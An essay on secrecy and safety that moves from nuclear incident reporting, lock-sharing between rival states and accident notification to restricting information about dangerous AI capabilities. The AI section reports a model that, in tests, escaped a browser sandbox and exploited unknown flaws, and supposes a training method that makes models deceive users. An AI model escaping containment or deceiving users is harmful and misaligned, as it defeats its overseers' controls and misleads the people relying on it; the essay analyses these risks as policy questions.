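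### Why people hide their own mistakes

Inspectors see only part of what happens at a site, so they depend on workers to tell them the rest. Suppose a technician drops a tool on a warhead's casing and sees no damage. If he reports it, he faces an inquiry and may lose his certification for nuclear work, but if he keeps quiet, probably nothing will happen. A report would mostly benefit other people, who may avoid the same mistake.

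Let *p* be the penalty that someone who has made a mistake expects for reporting it, *P* the penalty if he hides it and is found out, and *q* the chance of that happening. If he thinks only of himself, he reports when *p* is less than *q* × *P*. Suppose *P* is five times *p* and *q* is one in fifty. The expected penalty for hiding the mistake is then a tenth of the penalty for reporting it.

Near misses can warn of danger before serious damage occurs, but they leave little trace, so a concealed one is unlikely to be discovered. Harsher punishment for concealment therefore barely helps. A safety office does better to bring the penalty for reporting a mistake close to zero. Otherwise the reports stop, managers take the lack of reports as a sign of safety, and they spend the money elsewhere until a mistake does damage that nobody can hide.

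In January 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. After visiting the missile bases, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that most had cheated to get perfect scores, not just to pass, because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. As a result, the Air Force no longer knew which officers needed more training. This is the best argument against publishing the grades of individual units, since public embarrassment would make cheating more likely. The Pentagon did not rely on that argument when it made inspection grades secret in 2017.

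### Confidential reports in aviation and the armed forces

Civil aviation found a way to lower *p* after an accident near Washington. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident through United's internal reporting scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

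The Federal Aviation Administration began a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts may telephone for details, then remove the name and return the strip of the form that identifies the sender, keeping no copy. If the aviation agency later learns of the violation by other means, the strip proves that the person reported it. The agency will then normally waive the penalty if the report went in within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean recent record.

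The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a searchable database, so an airline can learn from a competitor's near miss. NASA has received about two million reports. Nobody can use them to measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report, but they are very useful for discovering that a hazard exists.

The American armed forces protect statements about accidents through a legal rule called the safety privilege. In the Reynolds case, the Air Force had kept an accident report from the widows by citing military secrets. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court accepted a different reason, which was that witnesses had spoken to Air Force investigators on the promise that their words would be used only to prevent accidents. The court thought witnesses would be less frank if lawyers could obtain what they said,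 but it allowed the release of mechanics' factual findings about the propellers. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not get such confidential statements through a freedom of information request either.

After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force usually holds two investigations. A safety board hears witnesses in confidence and looks for ways to prevent another accident. A separate board gathers evidence for the public, for lawsuits and for discipline, and normally publishes its report. The families in the Reynolds case could have learned about the missing heat shields from a public report like this without seeing any witness's confidential statement.

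Cleared inspectors cannot replace public scrutiny if the military also keeps accidents secret from them. In May 2014 three airmen damaged a Minuteman III missile while trying to find a fault in its silo in Colorado. The Air Force classified the accident report and released only a short summary, after the Associated Press had asked about the case for more than a year. It also did not tell the team that was reviewing the missile force for Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel at the time, so the reviewers did not know to ask about the accident, even though they had clearances and Hagel's mandate.

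### Peer review among nuclear power companies

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the reports private, but the chief executives learn one another's grades, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

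In the 1980s, reviewers repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. Rees concluded that the institute's persuasion worked partly because companies knew that a regulator backed it and could close their plants.

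The institute also collected reports on equipment failures and human errors, and shared them with the Commission on condition that it not release them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to Ralph Nader, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commission refused, and the resulting lawsuit lasted eight years.

In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by seven votes to four. The majority held that commercial information that a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. It reasoned that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would otherwise stop sharing its reports or make them less candid. The court applied a stricter test to information that the government compels companies to provide.

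The dissenters worried that an agency could help a company avoid disclosure by asking for information instead of requiring it. The danger is real, and the same question arises over incident reports from AI companies. In nuclear power, however, the ruling did less harm than it might have, because the law already required plants to report serious events and the Commission published those reports. The institute's confidential files added detail to this public record but did not replace it.

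### What has to stay public

Warhead work has no comparable public record, so copying only the confidential half of these systems would make matters worse. The rules on confidentiality and their exceptions must be public, because people who report problems need to know in advance what is protected. Neighbours and legislators need to know about every accident that injured someone, released radioactivity or damaged a weapon, and its general cause. Otherwise an organisation could hide negligence by accepting a confidential report of it.

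Engineers at other sites need the lessons from confidential reports, with names and sensitive details removed. A warning about corroded connectors or cast-iron fittings can go to every plant without the location of the vault where they were found. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether anyone acts on the reports. Publishing the number of open safety recommendations, with the date of each and the office responsible, would give an enemy almost no useful information. It would also make it harder for officials to answer a warning with study after study, as they did with the W69.

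Finally, the public has to know when inspectors are denied access. Congress already requires the Safety Board to report every six months on requests the Energy Department has refused. In early 2026, the NNSA cut off access to the reports and databases from Nevada without telling the Board's staff. If all dealings between inspectors and the department had been confidential, people outside the government would probably never have found out.

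## How secrecy between nuclear-armed states affects accident risk

Inspectors with security clearance can examine only their own government's weapons. But an accidental detonation in Russia, China or Pakistan could spread fallout across borders, and a government that mistook the explosion for an attack might fire its own missiles. Every nuclear-armed state therefore has a selfish reason to want its enemies' weapons to be safe.

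Helping a rival prevent nuclear accidents is risky for both countries. An engineer who explains how to make a warhead safer may reveal how his own country's warheads work. The help may also make the rival's arsenal easier to use, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons can keep more of them assembled and hand them to officers far from the capital. The rival also has to describe weapons it would rather hide.

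In the terms for weighing secrecy, *B* is often high because the audience is a foreign weapons programme. *C* can also be high, and the country that keeps the secret bears part of it.

### Why a lock is hard to give away

Governments have argued most about sharing permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by one young American sentry. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, notes that they were originally meant to stop allies from using the weapons without permission. President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to install the locks in June 1962.

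Designers put a switch between the arming controls and the parts that fire the weapon, and the switch closes only when someone enters the right code. Later versions accept longer codes and can disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

Building the lock into a warhead is much harder. An intruder who can bypass the switch doesn't need the code, so designers have to place the switch where nobody can bypass it without ruining the weapon. This requires knowing how that particular warhead works. An American engineer who fitted a lock to a foreign warhead would learn its design, and one who explained how a lock was installed in an American warhead would reveal the American design. The lock must also open reliably after years in storage, or the weapon will fail when its owner needs it.

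The same difficulty applies to devices that prevent accidents. The idea of a weak link is easy to understand, but an engineer needs detailed knowledge of the warhead and a lot of test data to choose the right part.

### Ding's explanation

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, asks why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries but not others, and argues that the answer depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers usually pass on by working together. Neither government will allow that unless it trusts the other side's experts not to spy and its own not to reveal too much. This trust comes largely from earlier contact between the scientists.

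Ding studied American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He compared his theory with explanations based on how hostile the governments were and on the rules against spreading nuclear weapons.

The Soviet case suggests that governments sometimes help rivals as well as friends. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The Soviet Union later developed blocking devices of its own. Sharing the idea carried little risk, and the Americans left Soviet engineers to work out the installation.

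Cooperation went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States supplied Russia with armoured blankets, improved railway cars and emergency equipment for moving warheads, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on warhead safety and security. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun visiting each other in 1992, which fits Ding's theory. But relations between the governments were unusually good, and US officials feared what might happen to the Russian arsenal, so this case alone cannot show that trust between scientists was decisive.

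Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, suggests another explanation in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Americans and Russians worked together as peers, while China, with 45 known nuclear tests to America's 1,054, would clearly have more to learn. A government gives away less by cooperating when the other side already knows most of what the government's experts might accidentally reveal.

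### What the law allows

American officials who want to help also face legal limits. The Atomic Energy Act, which cut off Britain in 1946, now lets the president share weapon design information with a foreign government only under strict conditions. Among other things, the country must already have made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons and must contribute materially to the common defence. Neither China nor Pakistan could easily meet the defence condition. In 1994 Congress allowed some narrower exchanges, such as those needed to help another state account for its weapons.

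Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire them. The treaty counts only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so Pakistan and India, which tested later, are legally in the same category as countries without nuclear weapons.

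The treaty does not clearly forbid safety advice, even to Pakistan. Pakistan already has nuclear weapons, and advice about fences or locks would not help it make them. But advice about building a lock into a warhead could also help improve the warhead, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend against giving it.

### France and the guessing game

The French case shows how officials tried to get around the law, and how help with safety can lead to other kinds of help. In 1989 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, reported in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had secretly assisted the French nuclear programme since 1973. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials. His most surprising claim was that the Americans had used "negative guidance". French scientists described what they were doing or planning, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right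 track. The Americans could then say that they had never handed over a design.

President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed that it had shared some weapons information with France but disputed Ullman's view that this was almost certainly illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. France also confirmed the help and insisted that its deterrent remained independent, according to the newspaper's *The World* (1989).

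Documents released later support much but not all of Ullman's account. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) dates the start of the programme to 1970–71, earlier than Ullman did. At first the programme covered nuclear safety, computer exports and the reliability of existing French missiles. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, officials argued over the missile help but had fewer objections to advice on safety procedures. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, presented these limited steps to him as a political gesture that would not greatly change American policy.

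In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, went further and asked for negative guidance on the trigger of a new warhead. Burr quotes Kissinger explaining that the Americans could tell the French, "That's the wrong way." The documents do not show when such guidance began, and in 1975 a White House official told the French that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. But some of Ullman's sources admitted that nobody knew what American and French scientists had told each other over lunch and dinner.

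Negative guidance could be useful for safety, since an engineer can warn a colleague away from a dangerous design without describing a better one. But each answer saves the other side time, and a long series of answers can reveal a lot. The United States could accept this because France was an ally.

### China's request

China asked for help with coded locks in the early 1980s. Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Hecker recounts that the Chinese gave Agnew free access to the base and that Agnew took their request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

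The department's reason looks weak. China had tested a bomb in 1964, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and a lock is neither a weapon nor control over one. The Atomic Energy Act was a more serious obstacle. The refusal fits Ding's theory better than it fits political hostility, since the two governments were then cooperating against the Soviet Union but their weapons scientists had barely met.

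In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China seemed to have designed its weapons mainly for reliability and to depend on careful handling for safety. The weapons apparently lacked insensitive explosive and were not designed to be one-point safe. Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October, and his hosts were particularly interested in collaborating on weapon safety.

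The State Department limited the first projects to preventing the spread of weapons and protecting nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that these projects would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. The programme held five major workshops in two years, and in Beijing in June 1998 it demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

Contact between China and the American laboratories ended the following year, when the Chinese government broke it off after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs, not to copy American warheads. The panel also advised assessing the laboratory contacts separately, since they might help with safety.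 Hecker says the government ignored this advice.

From 2003 to 2006 officials tried to restart the programme. A Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. US officials were willing to say it was legal but could not agree to say it was beneficial. Cooperation continued at civilian sites, where Hecker thinks it greatly improved the protection of nuclear material. He now describes military and technical nuclear cooperation between the United States and China as "essentially nonexistent". NTI (2026) also reports that rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from the two countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

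Hecker makes a good case that when American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped cooperating, the United States lost a chance to make Chinese weapons safer and one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme. But he helped create the cooperation, and some of his own evidence supports the people who distrusted it. He believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories did science, which they could learn without seeing classified documents. He also believes that China then rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines.

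Safety and military improvements were also hard to separate. In 1994 Hecker's hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. During the week of his visit, without his knowledge, China tested principles for a more advanced warhead that later helped it put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive explosive, so the claim about safety was also true. American refusal may have delayed this safety improvement but did not prevent it.

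Ding's theory explains why help with warheads did not come first, but not why the programme ended. By 1999, scientists at Los Alamos and in the Chinese weapons programme had known each other for years, and domestic politics ended their cooperation anyway. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reasonably concludes from the history of coded locks that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, but this case shows that such contact isn't sufficient.

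### Pakistan after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detection equipment and training. The newspaper had known about the programme for more than three years but delayed publishing the story at the government's request.

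The US government also debated offering Pakistan coded locks and decided against it, largely for legal reasons. Many Pakistani officials would probably have refused them. They suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would disable the weapon, and they did not want American experts to learn where the weapons were. Pakistan says it developed its own locks.

The Pakistani suspicion was reasonable, because people who install a lock are well placed to defeat it. Explaining an idea may therefore work better between rivals than supplying a finished device, since Pakistani engineers can use the idea without letting anyone near a warhead. But neither outsiders nor most Pakistanis can check whether the engineers have built the lock well.

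### When an accident looks like an attack

A government that has had an accident may need to explain it to a rival within minutes. The B-52 that crashed near Thule Air Base, Greenland, on 21 January 1968 was on patrol partly to check on the warning radar there. Foam cushions near a heating vent in the cabin caught fire, the crew bailed out, and the bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base.

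The conventional explosive in all four hydrogen bombs detonated, but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If it had, the explosion at the base could have been mistaken for a Soviet attack, which is the kind of false alarm Sagan worried about. The Soviet government could have denied responsibility over the hotline set up in 1963, but could not have proved its innocence. It probably could not have suggested the true explanation either, because the Air Force had not publicised the patrol.

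Such a detonation was very unlikely, and even after one, commanders might have waited for more evidence. But the patrol's secrecy would have made it harder for them to reach the right conclusion. The secrecy also hid an arrangement with Denmark, which governed Greenland and publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1957 the Danish prime minister had privately signalled that he would not object to them at Thule, but the Danish public did not learn this until 1995.

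In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of any unidentified objects detected by their warning systems that could create a risk of war. In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 in the Atlantic, east of Bermuda. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, informed President Reagan the next day.

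India was much slower to speak after it accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. Pakistani radar tracked the missile from northern India until it crashed near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch, damaging some property but killing nobody. During the flight, Pakistani officers could see the missile's speed and course but could not know that the launch was a mistake or what the missile carried.

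The Indian crew knew at once that they had fired the missile. Pakistan announced the intrusion at a press conference on 10 March, but India did not admit responsibility until 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. The two armies had a hotline, and Pakistan asked why India had not used it immediately. A 2007 agreement requires the two governments to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but it does not clearly cover conventional missiles. Another requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles.

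India's first explanation was incomplete. In August 2022 its air force dismissed three officers and blamed departures from standard procedure. In 2024, in a case brought by one of the officers, the air force told a court that the crew had left the missile's electrical connectors attached and had not stopped the launch. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. It may have had good reasons to keep Pakistani officers away from its launchers, but it could have told Pakistan within minutes that the launch was an accident and the missile was unarmed, without revealing how a launcher works.

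Pakistan did not retaliate, possibly because it saw a single missile in a period of relative calm. The same silence during a crisis would be much more dangerous.

### What happened to the lessons of false alarms

Secrecy also affects what governments learn when warning systems wrongly report an attack. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens as if it were real. The press found out quickly, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. Two senators published a report on the failures that October. The Air Force moved software testing to a separate site so that test data could not enter the live system.

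The Soviet Union kept its false alarm of September 1983 secret until the 1990s. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false. Soviet engineers investigated and changed the system despite the secrecy, but the Americans did not know that Soviet satellites could produce this error. Less than two months later, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons, without knowing that a false warning might reach Moscow at the same time.

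In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but it never opened.

Warning another government also does little good if its officials do not pass the warning on. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket. It had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin.

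### The case for hiding weaknesses

A government may have a good reason to hide faults in its weapons from a rival, because deterrence depends on the rival believing that enough weapons would survive an attack and work. In February 1970 the French president, Georges Pompidou, acknowledged to US President Nixon that French missiles might not reach their targets, according to the Wilson Center. Telling Moscow the same thing might have made the French force useless as a deterrent, even if every missile still had some chance of getting through.

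Hiding weaknesses in a nuclear force can also reduce the risk of accidents. If a government thinks its enemy could destroy its weapons in a surprise attack, it has reason to keep them assembled, move them often and let junior commanders fire them. Each of these makes an accident or unauthorised use more likely. If it believes the enemy cannot find its weapons or does not know about their faults, it can keep them locked in storage. China long kept a small force with most of its warheads stored away from their missiles, and secrecy about their locations probably made this easier.

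The argument for secrecy is strongest for locations, numbers and faults that would stop a weapon from firing. It gives less reason to hide the general idea of a coded lock, which a rival cannot use to attack anything. It gives almost no reason to delay telling a rival about an accident the rival can already see. Gorbachev admitted in his message about K-219 that one submarine was in trouble, but this did not help the Americans find the others.

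## Restricting information about dangerous AI capabilities

Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide which facts to withhold and from whom. Some AI systems can now find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and their developers worry that such systems could also help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Governments kept the bomb secret from the start, but AI researchers published most of their work until recently, so people who want secrecy in AI have had to argue for it.

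### What a developer can withhold

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", or keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer can also withhold other things, and each choice affects different people.

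| What the developer withholds | What a malicious person could do with it | Who else loses by not having it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model unsupervised and remove its safeguards | Outside researchers, and countries without large data centres |
| Training methods | Build a similar model, given enough money and computing power | Other developers, including those trying to make models safer |
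| Hazardous answers, such as instructions for making a weapon | Follow them | Few people, unless the model also refuses harmless questions |
| Details of dangerous-capability tests | Learn which kinds of attack work best | Outsiders who want to check the developer's claims |
| Access to a capability, such as finding flaws in software | Use it for as long as the access lasts | People who would use it to repair their own systems |

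A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model over the internet, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied. This is a good reason to be more careful about releasing weights than about offering access, even when both provide the same capability.

### The publication debate

In *Information Hazards*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb, which may be all that a skilled team needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. For example, a warning about one of the many ways to do harm may lead an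 adversary to try that one first.

Model weights are a data hazard, and a new training method is mainly an idea hazard. Test results can be an attention hazard, because a developer that says its model is good at attacking browsers also tells attackers that such models are worth using for this. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, as the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* probably did. He listed the ways knowledge can do harm but did not weigh them against its benefits.

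AI researchers argued publicly in 2019 about restricting information about dangerous capabilities. That February OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but withheld the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released them in stages and published the largest in November. By then two master's students at Brown University had copied the model and released their version, partly to show that withholding the weights was futile. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

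The students succeeded because OpenAI had published its method and the training was fairly cheap. Withholding weights should delay rivals much longer when training a similar model costs many millions of dollars.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that both sides in the GPT-2 argument had borrowed too much from computer security. They asked whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

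How much disclosure helps defenders varies a lot between fields. When someone reports a software flaw, programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, so disclosure usually helps defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Disclosure helped defenders much less in that case, because the main remedy was to replace the locks. It helps even less in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to design a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

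Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour attackers more often than computer security research does, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and letting outsiders hold laboratories to account.

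Their analysis is mostly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix considers accidents, where a careless user takes the place of the attacker and the main remedy is to fix the technology itself. Outside researchers may find the fix after publication, or the developer may delay publication until it has one. Publication can also make an AI accident more likely, because more people can misuse a model carelessly once they have its weights, whereas publishing a warhead's faults does not make a fire near it more likely.

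### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. In tests, Astra broke out of the protected part of a browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

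OpenAI announced that the flaws existed but gave the details only to people who could fix them. The American government could have done the same with the W69 warhead.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Other approved defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these limits would also prevent businesses and government agencies from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses. The safeguards may also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

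OpenAI's Daybreak security project works rather like a system of clearances run by a private company. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described it in August as having two tiers, Blue and Red, for approved users only. Customers in the Red tier use the models to attack systems with the owners' permission, a standard way to look for weaknesses.

Since October, OpenAI has widened access but still chooses who gets it. In early November, the company offered a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reported further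 tools a week later, including one that prepares repairs for human engineers to review. The company has also given its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

Poland's national cyber response team used the models to help find six flaws in software made by the router manufacturer MikroTik. OpenAI writes that MikroTik's fixes prevented attacks the team had already observed. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the example illustrates what defenders lose when they have no access. That loss is part of *C* when weighing secrecy.

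The best argument for the restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally good model. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA relays two somewhat different reports of what happened. In one, the model developed ways to exploit 948 flaws, while in the other, OpenAI prepared repairs for 948 potential problems. Either way, the people responsible for the software had a chance to act first. This argument supports a delay rather than permanent secrecy, and the delay helps only if enough defenders have access to the model.

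Some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They have a good point about tasks that open-weight models already do well, since withholding help with those tasks from defenders prevents very little misuse. Their argument is weaker for attacks that only Astra can carry out.

### Proposals to classify AI research

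Some people want the government to make these decisions. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let federal agencies classify AI research done outside government. They think such a law would be sound policy, and compare computer chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science.

They cite the fact that no group other than a government is publicly known to have a nuclear weapon as evidence that secrecy has worked. This is weak evidence, because strict control of uranium and plutonium could explain it equally well. Their better example, from Quist's history of classification, is that the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues voluntarily withheld several papers on fission in 1940. The most important paper reported a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work very well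 in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it.

Quist thought the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result. If so, withholding one paper had a very high *B*. But that value depended on the German mistake, and a government cannot count on its rivals making similar mistakes. Rivals can also test many AI ideas on computers they already own.

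In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is a serious obstacle to restricting such information. Courts presume that the government cannot lawfully forbid a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher interpret that case to mean that the government can block a publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

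The government could show judges what a hydrogen bomb does. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government had no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. AI agents have since broken into real companies' computers, so the danger is less speculative, but it would still be hard to prove that a particular research paper will cause a disaster. The *Progressive* case gives little guidance because the government dropped it before an appeal court ruled.

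Model weights may have less protection as speech than research does, because they are instructions for a machine. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts that heard his case treated the readable source code as speech, though their rulings do not bind other courts. Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms are similar to source code, since engineers write, read and discuss them.

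If they are right, a law that licensed the release of weights would be easier to defend than one that classified research. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to the courts. The government would also concentrate on the more dangerous item, because someone with a research paper still has to build the model.

Congress would have to pass either law, since courts now expect agencies to have clear legal authority for rules of such economic importance. Ordinary rule-making might also be too slow, because White House officials can review an important rule twice, for up to 90 days each time, with a public comment period in between.

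A "born secret" rule would avoid some of this delay by applying to new research automatically, but officials would struggle to define what it covered. Restricted Data concerns nuclear weapons and a few materials, whereas a single AI training method may improve both a medical tool and a program for attacking computers.

Classifying information about dangerous AI capabilities could also make accidents more likely. In the early 1950s, people who handled nuclear weapons could not get clearances quickly enough to read about them. If an AI company discovered that a common training method made models deceive their users, engineers elsewhere would need to know at once, but the company might have to wait for permission to tell them. Any law restricting this information should therefore exempt warnings about faults.

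### Testing for nuclear knowledge

Nuclear secrecy already limits what AI companies can test. Suppose an engineer asks a model how to design a warhead and gets a detailed answer. Without secret information, he probably cannot tell whether it is correct. If it is, it may count as Restricted Data, and then he is not allowed to keep it or send it to a colleague for checking. A government expert could recognise a correct answer but could not safely say so. Even just marking many answers right or wrong would work like the "negative guidance" that American officials gave French weapon scientists.

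Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dealt with this problem by having government experts do the testing. It began working with the NNSA, the American warhead agency, in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic's staff a list of warning signs they were allowed to see, which they used to write artificial conversations for testing the classifier. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and began using the classifier on real conversations.

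This is a sensible use of secrecy, because people who know what a dangerous answer looks like can help prevent one without publishing it. *C* is also small if the classifier rarely interrupts students or reactor engineers. But artificial conversations may not resemble the questions a real bomb-maker would ask, and Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's own tests of its models. The classifier also cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

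### Arguments against restriction

Two historical studies give reasons to doubt that secrecy would work well for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises both in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, from 2022, the philosopher Toby Ord studied the making of the atomic bomb and was struck by how much Soviet spies had learned. He argued that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, an AI project's main ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. A developer that put off safety work until just before it built a very powerful system would then have almost no time to do it.

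Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. In 2021 they argued that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. The separation of Sandia from the Air Force supports the claim about deliberation, and the history of American and Chinese weapon scientists offers some support for the claim about trust.

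Secrecy can be useful even if secrets eventually leak. Better security could have delayed the Soviet bomb by the one or two years that spying probably saved. An AI developer could use a similar delay to make its systems safer, but would waste it by only building something more powerful. Bostrom suggested that secrets may leak faster as a country's technological lead grows. If so, racing further ahead could simply give everyone more destructive technology sooner.

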